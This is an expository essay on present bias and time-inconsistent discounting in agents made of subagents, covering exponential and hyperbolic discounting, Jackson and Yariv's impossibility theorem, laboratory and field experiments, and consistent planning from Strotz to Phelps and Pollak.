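# Precommitment and self-modification in present-biased composite agents

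## Discounting, present bias and agents made of parts

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the further in the future it lies. Economists use it to describe how people save, borrow and put things off. Computer scientists build it into artificial agents that collect rewards over time, partly because an agent that might run forever would otherwise have to add up infinite sums, as Lattimore and Hutter note in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). Under most ways of discounting, an agent can make a plan, learn nothing new, and later want to break it. The best-known form of this inconsistency is present bias, in which the agent discounts a delay more steeply when it starts now than when it starts later, so its choices can reverse as the rewards come near. Some agents have this bias from the start. Others acquire it by combining the preferences of several parts, each of which discounts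 at its own constant rate. Researchers have long asked what people do when they foresee such a reversal. The question is newer for AI systems, which may be able to change their own preferences in ways that people cannot.

### Three discount functions

A discount function D(t) is the weight an agent gives to a benefit t periods away, with D(0) = 1. To value a plan, the agent multiplies the benefit in each period by its weight and adds up the results.

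The exponential function is D(t) = δ^t, where the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. A higher δ means more patience. The factor is the same between any two neighbouring periods, however far away they are. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this form in 1937 and, as Miller and Yampolskiy point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were. But an agent that faces the same chance of dying in every period, and cares about nothing afterwards, does discount exponentially. Anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate i also discounts money this way, with δ = 1/(1 + i).

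The hyperbolic discount function is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means less patience. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives its discount rate at horizon t as k/(1 + kt), which falls as the horizon lengthens. With k = 1, the rate is 100 per cent per period at the start and 10 per cent nine periods out. Psychologists fitted curves of this family first to animal behaviour and then to human behaviour. For an immortal agent, the hyperbola's weights shrink so slowly that they add up to infinity. Lattimore and Hutter fix this by raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1.

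The quasi-hyperbolic function has the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Everything after the present is discounted by an extra factor, β, and from then on discounting is exponential. When β = 1, the whole function is exponential. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and Laibson (1997) used it in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* for conflicts within a single person.

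| Function | Weights at delays 0, 1, 2, 3 | Discount factor from each period to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.667, 0.75 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 1, 0.594, 0.588, 0.582 | 0.594, 0.99, 0.99 |

The right-hand column shows the present bias. Both hyperbolic forms discount the step from now to the next period far more heavily than any later step.

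### A reversal in numbers

Miller and Yampolskiy give an example of an agent that multiplies the value of a benefit t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, it values the 16 at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30/3 = 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday, it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16. Its preference reverses even though its circumstances turned out exactly as expected and its discounting formula did not change.

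An exponential agent cannot reverse its preference between Monday and Tuesday. On Monday it compares 16δ with 30δ², and on Tuesday it compares 16 with 30δ, which is the same comparison divided by δ. The agent prefers to wait for the 30 on both days if δ is above 16/30, about 0.53, and prefers the 16 on both days if δ is below that.

A present-biased agent does not reverse every choice either. With the quasi-hyperbolic weights in the table, waiting is worth 0.594 × 30, or about 17.8, on Tuesday. This is more than 16, so the agent carries out its plan to wait. If the 30 is reduced to 20, the agent still plans on Monday to wait, because it values waiting at 11.8 and the alternative at 9.5. On Tuesday those values are 11.9 and 16, so it abandons the plan. How much harm the bias does therefore depends on which choices the agent faces.

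O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) introduced the term "present-biased preferences" in *Doing It Now or Later* to name the human tendency rather than a discount curve. In their example, people choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that nearly everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that most of the same people would put the work off when April 1 came.

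### Weights tied to a delay and weights tied to a date

The reversal happens because the weights depend on distance from the present, so they change as time passes. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the first formal treatment of the problem in economics, illustrated this with a glass of champagne on September 26. If the drinker weights that pleasure by how many months away it is, the weight will probably rise as September approaches, but if the weight comes from the day being the drinker's birthday, it stays the same. Strotz proved that if weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only kind under which an agent that keeps reconsidering its plan will keep confirming it.

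Calendar-date discounting, in which weights attach to fixed dates, escapes that result. If the same hyperbola is fixed to the days of the week, Monday always has a weight of 1, Tuesday 1/2 and Wednesday 1/3. On Tuesday the 16 still counts for 8 and the 30 for 10, so the agent waits as planned. The shape of the function doesn't matter once weights attach to dates, but among functions of delay, only the exponential keeps the agent's plans consistent. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* (Rasmusen, 2008) is therefore nearly right to conclude that what matters is whether time is relative or objective, and not the function's shape.

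Lattimore and Hutter's theorem covers both cases, since it applies however an agent's weights change with its age. The agent is time-consistent exactly when, at each later age, its weights on the remaining future are its original weights on that future multiplied by some common factor. A common factor doesn't change which plan ranks highest. An agent that counts every reward before a fixed final step in full and ignores everything after it is therefore time-consistent, even though its discounting isn't exponential.

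An agent that always looks two steps ahead is time-inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter put one in an environment where the reward for stopping grows with every step of delay. At the first step it plans to stop at the second, for a reward of 2/3. At the second step it prefers to continue for one more step, and it keeps postponing this way forever, so it never collects a reward. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth discount in the same way, but this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games reward delay like that.

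### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse. Preferences are *stationary* if, at a single date, pushing two options back by the same delay does not change which one the agent prefers. They are *time invariant* if the agent has the same preferences over delayed options at every date, with delays measured from that date. They are *time consistent* if a plan that is best today is still best when its later steps arrive.

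Three choices are enough to see how these fit together. Four agents face them below, and the cells show what each one picks.

| Agent | Monday: 16 now or 30 on Tuesday | Monday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday | Tuesday: 16 now or 30 on Wednesday | Property the choices satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 30 | 30 | 30 | All three |
| Hyperbolic in delay | 16 | 30 | 16 | Time invariance |
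| Hyperbolic in calendar date | 16 | 30 | 30 | Time consistency |
| Exponential, but δ drops from 0.9 to 0.5 overnight | 30 | 30 | 16 | Stationarity |

No row satisfies exactly two properties, because Halevy proved that any two imply the third. The argument for each pair is short. Suppose that on Monday an agent prefers 30 on Tuesday to 16 immediately.

- *Stationarity and time invariance give time consistency.* By stationarity the agent also prefers, on Monday, 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday. By time invariance it will still wait a day for 30 when Tuesday comes. Monday's plan and Tuesday's choice agree.
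- *Stationarity and time consistency give time invariance.* By stationarity Monday's plan is to wait for Wednesday's 30, and by time consistency the agent still wants to on Tuesday. It therefore treats "now or tomorrow" on Tuesday as it did on Monday.
- *Time invariance and time consistency give stationarity.* By time invariance the agent will wait on Tuesday, and by time consistency it must already have wanted that on Monday. So on Monday, pushing both options back a day made no difference.

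Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, show that the result holds for whole streams of consumption as well as for single payments. They also observe that quasi-hyperbolic preferences are time invariant. A standard present-biased agent always applies the same discounting rule to delays measured from the present, which makes its plans inconsistent over time. To become consistent, it has to give up either its present bias or its practice of measuring delays from the present.

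People can have one of the three properties without the other two. Halevy asked 117 students to choose between $100 and a slightly different sum a week later. They chose once with the $100 payable immediately and once with it payable in four weeks, then chose again when the four weeks were up. Taking every choice at face value, 56 students were time-consistent, and 15 of those were not stationary. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 were stationary, because their patience had changed between the two sessions, as in the bottom row of the table. Only three students showed exactly the pattern that a fixed hyperbolic function predicts. Some of the rest may have been short of cash on one of the days. So the fact that an agent breaks its plans does not show that it is present-biased.

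The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2017), in *Time consistency and stationarity*, thinks time invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks. Someone who likes wine now and then, had none yesterday and will have some in nine days may sensibly want wine today and none in ten days. These preferences violate stationarity, yet the drinker and the drinker's later self agree about day ten. According to Schwarz, Halevy's comparisons tacitly assume that the value of a reward does not depend on what comes before and after it. The proof still holds, since it needs only rankings of single dated payments. But his objection limits how many real choices such rankings describe, and it means that an apparent reversal is not always a conflict.

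### Selves and subagents

Economists usually handle a real conflict by treating the agent at each date as a separate decision-maker, a *self*. Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared the situation to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate and every year the current eldest dies. Laibson models a T-period consumption problem as a game with T players, each in charge for one period. Each self can affect only the selves that come after it.

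A *subagent* is a part of an agent that has its own preferences and exists at the same time as the other parts, so subagents can bargain with each other. A *composite agent* is an agent whose choices come from combining its subagents' preferences. Millner and Heal's examples are groups, such as families deciding how much to save or business partners splitting profits between payouts and investment. An AI system that weighs several objectives with different time horizons could also be a composite agent.

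A composite agent can be divided into subagents and also into selves at different times. Suppose it has a patient and an impatient subagent, both present on Monday and Tuesday. Each subagent may discount exponentially and never change its mind. The agent's Monday and Tuesday selves may still disagree, because a sum of different exponential functions with fixed weights is not exponential.

### What the agent foresees and what it can do

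A *naive* agent wrongly expects its later selves to follow its plan, while a *sophisticated* agent predicts what they will do. O'Donoghue and Rabin give both agents the same preferences, so they differ only in this forecast. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, a naive person plays video games today, sincerely intending to clean the room tomorrow, and then does the same thing the next day. A sophisticated person might clean half the room now, or promise a roommate $1,000 if the job isn't done by the next day.

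That promise is what Strotz called a *precommitment*. It removes or penalises later options so that later selves carry out today's plan. In the Monday case, the sophisticated agent values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10 on Monday, but expects to end up with the 16. It would give up any amount less than 2 on Monday to have the 16 removed as an option. Where precommitment is impossible, the agent can use what Strotz called *consistent planning* and choose the best plan among those that later selves will carry out without being bound.

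People have little beyond these two. An artificial agent might also have *self-modification*, a change to its own preferences or decision procedure, here to its discount function or the weights of its subagents. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) argue that any agent that is part of its own environment and can act on it flexibly can in principle modify itself, for instance by rewriting its source code. Miller and Yampolskiy expect artificial agents to have occasion to do so. They argue that if the preferences of an artificial general intelligence emerged unpredictably from its code, they would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But they count the possible discount functions without considering which ones training would favour, so "almost certainly" is too strong. They argue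 more convincingly that a system that takes on human preferences may also take on human present bias.

Whether a modification lasts depends on *reflective stability*. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, given the chance to change that respect, it chooses to keep it. *Reflective stability*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, gives the standard example of a machine that values only paperclips and so builds only successors that value paperclips. The entry contrasts this with a weaker property, reflective consistency, which requires only that the agent would accept staying as it is, even if it would also accept changing. For example, an agent content with any outcome above some threshold would approve a successor like itself, but it might also approve one that always seeks the maximum.

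So an agent that knows it is present-biased has three options. It can plan around its later selves, which on Monday means treating the 30 as out of reach. It can bind those selves to Monday's plan. Or it can rewrite itself so that on Tuesday it still wants what it wanted on Monday. The last two look clearly better from Monday's point of view, so it is puzzling that people seem to bind themselves so seldom, and it is an open question whether an AI would behave differently. Rewriting is harder for a composite agent, because the rewrite has to install a particular discount rate, and the patient and impatient subagents will want different ones. The rewritten agent will also still be able to modify itself, so the change lasts only if that agent has no reason to do so again.

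## How consistent parts make a present-biased whole

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume. Both discount exponentially, Constantine with a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience with 0.8, and they choose whatever gives the larger sum of their discounted utilities. Suppose they can each have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. They take the 10, because it is worth 10 + 10 = 20 in total and the 15 is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, the 10 is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 is worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. The next day, they face the original choice and take the 10.

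Constantine wants the 10 in both cases and Patience wants the 15, but the amounts at stake change. When the 10 is available today, Constantine loses 2.5 by waiting and Patience gains 2. With a day's notice, Constantine's loss halves to 1.25, while Patience's gain shrinks only to 1.6. So the pair plans to wait for the 15, but takes the 10 when the day arrives.

### Why a mixture is more patient about the distant future

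If subagent i has discount factor δᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the composite agent's discount function is D(t) = Σ wᵢδᵢ^t. Its discount factor from one period to the next, D(t+1)/D(t), is an average of the subagents' factors in which each one's share is proportional to wᵢδᵢ^t. The impatient terms die out first, so the average drifts towards the most patient subagent. For the household, with weights of one half each:

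| Delay t | Constantine's term | Patience's term | D(t) | Patience's share | Discount factor to the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 62% | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.445 | 72% | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.256 | 0.319 | 80% | 0.741 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 99% | 0.797 |

Waiting an extra day to get 15 instead of 10 makes sense if the daily discount factor is above 10/15, or about 0.667. The household's discount factor is below that for the first day and above it for every later day.

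Each rise equals the variance of the subagents' factors divided by their mean, both calculated with the current shares. At delay 0 the variance is 0.15² = 0.0225, and dividing by 0.65 gives the rise of 0.035 in the table. The variance is zero only if every subagent with any weight has the same factor, so Jackson and Yariv get present bias from any weighted sum of subagents that value consumption in the same way but differ in patience. The bias can be tiny, though. With factors of 0.94 and 0.96, the composite's factor rises from 0.95 to about 0.9501, and hardly any real choice would reverse.

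### From a mixture to the familiar curves

Some mixtures reproduce the standard present-biased functions exactly. For example, a mixture can give a weight of 0.4 to a subagent that cares only about the present, with a discount factor of 0, and 0.6 to a patient subagent with a factor of 0.99. The total is 1 at delay 0 and 0.6 × 0.99^t at every later delay t, when only the patient subagent contributes. This is the quasi-hyperbolic function with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, so β is the weight of the patient subagent.

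The hyperbola needs a whole population of subagents. If their discount factors are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the sum becomes an integral:

D(t) = ∫₀¹ δ^t dδ = 1/(t + 1)

Miller and Yampolskiy gave their agent this same function in the Monday and Tuesday example, so a composite of this kind would also reverse its choice there, although none of its subagents would.

The exact shape of the composite's discounting depends on how the subagents' utilities are scaled. A patient subagent discounts the future less, so its total utilities are larger and have more influence on a plain sum. Multiplying each utility by 1 − δ removes this advantage, because a constant stream then has the same total value for every subagent. The weights become 2/((t + 1)(t + 2)), which starts 1, 1/3, 1/6, 1/10. The discount factors between successive periods are now 0.33, 0.5 and 0.6, compared with 0.5, 0.67 and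 0.75 for the hyperbola. The composite is therefore less patient, but still present-biased.

### The impossibility theorem

Jackson and Yariv also asked whether some other way of combining subagents would avoid the problem. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- All subagents face the same stream of consumption. Each discounts exponentially and has a smooth utility function that increases with consumption.
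- The composite ranks streams by a smooth utility function of its own.
- If every subagent prefers one stream to another, so does the composite. This is unanimity, or Pareto efficiency.
- Putting the same first period in front of two streams never changes how the composite ranks them. Nor does changing a period in which the two streams are identical. Jackson and Yariv call this time consistency.

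It follows that the composite's discount factor is exactly that of one subagent. If subagents with equal patience also have the same tastes, the composite has that subagent's preferences, and Jackson and Yariv call the rule dictatorial. A composite that respects unanimity and gives any say to two subagents with different discount factors must break the last condition. In the short abstract *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv apply this to single decision-makers with several "personalities", who must also be time-inconsistent.

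The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans that a composite meeting the last condition must discount exponentially, with a single factor δ. Suppose Constantine and Patience compromise on a permanent factor of 0.65. Someone then offers to add 97 small units to their steady income today, remove 308 tomorrow and add 237 the day after.

| | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Total |
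|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine, 0.5 | +97 | −154 | +59 | +2 |
| Patience, 0.8 | +97 | −246 | +152 | +2 |
| Composite, 0.65 | +97 | −200 | +100 | −3 |

Constantine and Patience both want the change, but the composite rejects it, which violates unanimity. Constantine likes the extra consumption today, Patience likes the extra consumption at the end, and each will accept lower consumption on the middle day.

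The trick works for any compromise factor δ. Changing the three periods by 1 − γ, −2/δ and 1/δ², where γ is a small positive number, is worth (1 − δᵢ/δ)² − γ to a subagent with factor δᵢ. The square is positive whether the subagent is more or less patient than the composite, so every subagent gains if γ is small enough. The composite loses γ, because its square is zero. It can avoid opposing all its subagents only if δ equals some subagent's factor, since that subagent then loses γ too. A similar construction over five periods shows that the composite must also share that subagent's tastes.

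The theorem requires at least three periods and subagents that differ in patience. With only two periods, the composite can use an average discount factor without overruling a unanimous preference. If the subagents value consumption differently but discount at the same rate, the composite can average their utilities and stay consistent.

Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, points out that "dictatorial" is a weaker condition than it sounds, because the dictator need only match the composite for one given set of subagents' preferences. A rule that always adopts the median subagent's discount factor therefore counts as dictatorial, even though a different subagent may be the median once preferences change.

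Unanimity is a stronger requirement than it looks because it depends only on what the subagents want on the first day. By tomorrow, the change in the table means losing 308 at once and gaining 237 a day later, and both Constantine and Patience would refuse it. Pakhnin describes a result by Feng and Ke (2018), who require the composite to agree only when every subagent at every date prefers one stream to another. With this weaker requirement and shared tastes, a composite can discount exponentially at any factor above that of its least patient member, so the household's 0.65 would be acceptable. The impossibility therefore depends partly on letting today's subagents overrule their later selves.

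The theorem establishes inconsistency, but present bias requires a further step. Jackson and Yariv assume that the subagents share one utility function, with no upper or lower limit, and that the composite values a stream by a weighted sum of each period's utility, where the weights can follow any pattern. If the composite also respects unanimity, it must be a weighted sum of its subagents' valuations, and it is either dictatorial or present-biased.

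### Products, minimums and votes

Subagents that bargain might maximise the product of their utilities instead of the sum. Geometric rationality, an approach to decisions that averages utilities by multiplying them, uses this rule. In the household's original choice, the 10 today has a product of 10 × 10 = 100 and the 15 tomorrow has a product of 7.5 × 12 = 90, so they take the 10. With a day's notice the products are 40 and 36, and they still prefer the 10. Each extra day of notice multiplies both products by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the ranking never changes. For isolated payments, the product rule therefore gives exponential discounting at the geometric mean of the two factors, about 0.63, with no present bias.

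This stops being true once the household has an income. A small gain then raises the product by a percentage roughly equal to the sum of the percentage increases in the two people's totals. With a steady income of 1 a day, Constantine's total is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and Patience's is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. For small changes, the product rule is therefore a weighted sum, with a weight of 1/2 on Constantine's value for the gain and 1/5 on Patience's. The composite's daily discount factors start at 0.586, 0.617 and 0.652 and keep rising.

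Suppose that on Monday they can agree to give up 100 on Tuesday for 165 on Wednesday, both small amounts relative to their income. They will agree if their discount factor from Tuesday to Wednesday is above 0.606. On Monday that factor is 0.617, so they agree. If they bargain again on Tuesday, their remaining income is again worth 2 and 5 and the weights are unchanged, but the factor is now 0.586, so they cancel the deal. The trade would have gone through if they had kept to Monday's bargain. Jackson and Yariv therefore suggest that bargaining procedures that give several parties a say may need commitment devices.

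Not every rule errs towards the present. Maximin ranks streams by the utility of whichever subagent values them least. Pakhnin, citing a 2018 paper by Chambers and Echenique, lists it as both efficient and stationary, but it isn't stationary in the sense used here. With utilities scaled by 1 − δ, a payment of 1 at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 days is worth 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.063 to Constantine and 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.102 to Patience. Taking the lower value each time gives discount factors of 0.8, 0.78 and 0.5. This household would wait for the 15 today but choose the 10 if both options were two days further off, which is the opposite of present bias. (The rule isn't smooth, so the theorem doesn't cover it.)

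Voting fails in a different way. In an example from Jackson and Yariv, three subagents with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 choose between three streams by majority. With round numbers, the streams are worth this much to each:

| Discount factor | A: 10, 10, 10 | B: 11, 4, 16 | C: 12, 4, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 29 |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two votes to one. There is no overall winner, and the result depends on the order of the votes. Jackson and Yariv proved that such cycles exist whenever there are at least three subagents with the same tastes, no majority shares a discount factor, and the choice of streams is unrestricted. Pakhnin shows how even the median subagent's favourite plan loses to one that moves some consumption from the middle period to both ends, because the patient and impatient subagents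 both vote for the change. Jackson and Yariv's proof uses the same manoeuvre.

The cycle does not arise if the subagents vote only on each other's favourite plans. The favourite plan of the subagent with the median discount rate then beats all the others, and the composite discounts exponentially at that rate. This works because the vote excludes compromises that a majority would prefer to the winning plan.

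### Sixty planners in a laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people combine the interests of others who differ in patience. Sixty subjects at UCLA made 38 choices each, and every choice set the payoffs of a group of three other people. To control the group members' patience, the experimenters replaced periods with tokens of different colours. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 would get 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. The subjects mostly saw only the resulting payoffs. Choices were much the same in control sessions that showed the tokens.

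In one pair of choices, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 whatever happened.

| Choice | Sooner option | Total | Later option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 in period 1 or 160 in period 2 | 105, 105, 80 | 290 | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
| 105 in period 2 or 160 in period 3 | 21, 95, 80 | 196 | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximises the total picks the sooner option in the first row and the later one in the second. More than a third of the subjects made these choices. Across three such pairs, 75 per cent of the 60 planners were present-biased and only one was consistent. The rest were biased towards the future or inconsistent in mixed ways. Just under a third of the subjects chose as if they cared only about the total. The others also disliked inequality, most of them mildly.

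Nobody in this experiment waited for anything, so the planners' own impatience can't explain the result. Once a planner adds up payoffs, the reversal follows arithmetically. The experiment adds to the theory by showing that most people do something close enough to adding for the reversal to appear, even when they also care about fairness.

### What the theorem assumes about dates

Millner and Heal object that Jackson and Yariv's consistency condition is not time consistency. The condition compares two rankings by the same utility function, and its central part is stationarity. It implies something about a later choice only if the composite's preferences are also time invariant. Jackson and Yariv nearly concede this in a footnote, where they write that the concepts are similar when agents evaluate streams in the same way in each period.

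The theorem therefore shows only that the composite's preferences can't be stationary. Since any two of Halevy's three properties imply the third, the composite must also lack time invariance or time consistency, but it needn't lack both. It can remain time-consistent if its weights shift towards the patient subagents at the right speed. Pakhnin restates the theorem with time invariance as an explicit assumption, and in that form it is correct.

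The objection applies to the laboratory experiment too. Subjects made every choice in one session, between fixed streams. To test time consistency, the experimenters would have had to let the first period pass and then ask the subjects to choose again. Millner and Heal accept the results only as strong evidence against stationarity.

Much of the original claim still holds. Any composite that applies the same weights afresh at each date will be inconsistent, and if it uses weighted sums, it will be present-biased. This includes a household that renegotiates every month and an AI system whose designers set constant weights on objectives with different horizons. A composite can avoid the problem only if its preferences depend on something besides what lies ahead, such as how long it has been running. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*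 (2023) makes the corresponding claim for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. Non-Markovian rewards depend on the agent's history as well as its current state and action. A composite therefore needs some record of its past to avoid the inconsistency, though having one doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Groups that choose twice

In *Fickle groups*, Chaudhry and Hussain (2024) asked 425 female community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits, a normal part of their job, between two days a week apart. The workers did this a week before the first day and again on the day itself, both alone and in randomly formed pairs. They made each division at 15 exchange rates. At a rate of 0.8, for instance, each visit on the first day removed 0.8 of a visit from the second. One of each worker's 30 decisions then took effect.

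When the first day arrived, individuals assigned about 9 per cent fewer visits to it than they had a week earlier, and pairs assigned 13 per cent fewer. The individuals were already present-biased, so some of the pairs' bias must have come from their members, and only the extra four points can come from deciding jointly. An unexpectedly busy day is a poor explanation for the gap, because the same people decided in both roles. Pairs whose members differed more in their discount rates were more biased, as the theory predicts, but the bias of the more present-biased member mattered most.

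Chaudhry (2023), in *The Citizen and the State*, reports an earlier run with 244 university students, who had to photograph pages of a book. The shifts were larger, at 12 per cent for individuals and 21 per cent for pairs. Pairs were less biased when one member had much more bargaining power than the other, which makes sense if such a pair is close to a dictatorship.

A French experiment points the other way. In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) had 60 subjects attend three sessions four weeks apart and make decisions alone and in groups of five. Subjects stated what sum paid sooner would be as good as €100 paid later, or €500 for a group. Each group held four straw polls before a final vote, and the median answer became its decision. Individuals violated stationarity, time invariance and time consistency on some measures,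 while groups showed no significant violation of any of the three.

That is weak evidence of consistency, because there were only 12 groups. How the groups decided is more informative. They accepted no reduction for being paid sooner in 81 per cent of their decisions, compared with 42 per cent of individual decisions. They had mostly settled on the discount factor of their most patient members, and the impatient members rarely got what they wanted. The theorem allows a time-invariant group to be consistent only in this way. In a simulation where a planner combined the members' individual answers, the violations reappeared, though some were already present in those answers.

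Real households may be consistent without a dictator. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study of household spending in which Adams and colleagues rejected a model with one shared discount factor and fixed weights, but found considerable support for a model in which each member has a separate discount factor and the weights shift over time. Adams and colleagues attributed households' inconsistency to differences in patience, but Millner and Heal read the same finding as evidence that many households follow a consistent plan. The second model can fit a wider range of data, so its success is not conclusive.

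## Planning around later selves without binding them

A consistent planner predicts what each later self would do in any situation it might inherit, then picks the action with the best outcome given those responses. This takes foresight, but no contract, penalty or access to the agent's own code. In some standard problems, an agent that plans this way behaves exactly like one whose preferences never conflict, so the case for relying on planning alone is stronger than it may seem.

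### One unit over three days

Suppose an agent has one unit of food to last three days. Its utility on each day is the logarithm of what it eats, and it discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so each self gives today a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 0.5. With log utility, the marginal value of food on a given day is that day's weight divided by the amount eaten, so each self prefers to divide the food in proportion to the weights. The first self wants to eat 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 on the three days. But on the second day the agent has 0.50 left and weights of 1 and 0.5, so it eats two thirds of what remains.

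| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self's plan | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| What happens unbound | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

A naive agent ends up on the bottom row by surprise. A sophisticated agent knows what is coming and ends up there too. If it leaves an amount R, it expects the second self to eat 2R/3 and leave R/3, which the first self values at

0.5 ln(2R/3) + 0.5 ln(R/3) = ln R − 0.752

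An even split of R would be worth ln R − 0.693, so the second self's departure from it lowers the first self's utility by 0.059. This loss is the same for every R, so it doesn't change how much the first self should leave. The first self has a reason to leave less, since some of the food will go to the wrong day, and a reason to leave more, since the third day will be short of food. With log utility these reasons cancel exactly.

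A time-consistent agent that attached weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 to the three dates would also choose the bottom row and stick to it. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call a plan effectively consistent when naive and sophisticated agents both follow it and some unchanging preferences would also produce it. A standard objection to agents whose preferences change is that someone could lead them through a series of market trades that leaves them poorer, and the paper shows that this cannot happen to an agent with an effectively consistent plan. The first self does lose something, but it would give up only about 3 per cent of the unit to make the second self follow its plan.

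### Strotz's tangent and Pollak's correction

Strotz thought that every consistent planner acts like an exponential discounter, whose preferences don't change over time. Working in continuous time, he supposed that at each moment the agent controls its consumption for a very short interval. He held fixed both the total consumed in that interval and everything that happens afterwards, so the agent decides only how to spread the total over the interval. That decision depends only on how fast the discount function falls at zero delay. Since every later moment becomes the present in its turn, the same rate applies to all of them. He concluded that the planner acts on the exponential function that is tangent to its true discount function at zero delay.

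Discounting at the tangent rate would keep a hyperbolic agent from acting on its patience about the distant future. The function 1/(1 + kt) initially falls at rate k, so its tangent exponential is e^(−kt). With k = 1, the agent's true weight on a benefit nine periods away is 0.1, but it would act as if the weight were about 0.0001. When Strotz discussed whether to teach people to discount exponentially, he himself asked why the tangent rate should be the right one to teach.

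Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that the claim was wrong. As Encarnacion describes the method in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, Pollak began with a finite number of decision dates. For the last date, he found the path that the self deciding then would choose for any stock it might inherit. He then found the best path for the previous self, given what the last self would choose, and worked back to the present. Finally, he moved the dates closer together. With log utility, the resulting path is the same as a naive agent's and differs from Strotz's. According to Encarnacion, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

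Strotz's error was to hold fixed how much a self consumes in its short interval, when the self also chooses that amount and so how much to leave. With the k = 1 hyperbola, log utility and a stock that has to last nine periods, later selves will consume set proportions of whatever they inherit, so leaving 1 per cent more raises consumption by 1 per cent at every later moment. The value of leaving more therefore depends on the area under the whole discount function, which is ln 10, or about 2.30. The self consumes at a rate equal to its stock divided by that area, or 43 per cent of the stock per period. The area under Strotz's exponential is almost exactly 1, so his planner would start at 100 per cent. The correct rate is less than half of that because the self's patience about distant periods also affects how much it consumes now.

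Encarnacion accepts that the tangent rate is wrong but prefers a simpler fix. His agent replaces its discount function with an exponential one at the outset, choosing the rate that leaves the total weight on the whole period unchanged. In the nine-period example that rate is about 42 per cent, and initial consumption is the same as in Pollak's solution. But unless the agent can actually change how it discounts, its later selves would still discount hyperbolically and would depart from the exponential plan as soon as they took over. The fix is therefore a form of self-modification.

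In a footnote, Strotz distinguished two versions of the problem with separate periods. In the first, which matches his continuous model, the self in charge divides an amount between its own period and the next. In the second, each self chooses only its own period's consumption. Most later economists adopted the second version, though Strotz thought it looked "more complex and less fruitful" and had not finished working on it.

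### A game between generations

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, applied that version to a sequence of generations that discount quasi-hyperbolically. They called the case β = 1 perfect altruism. A passage quoted in *Perfect and total altruism* (2008) explains that a perfectly altruistic generation weighs itself against the next generation exactly as it weighs any future generation against the one after. When β is below 1, each generation favours itself but wants every later generation to be fair to its successor, though it controls only its own saving. Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2021), in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*, note that Phelps and Pollak recognised the sophisticated path as a Nash equilibrium, in which each generation's saving is its best response to the saving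 of the others.

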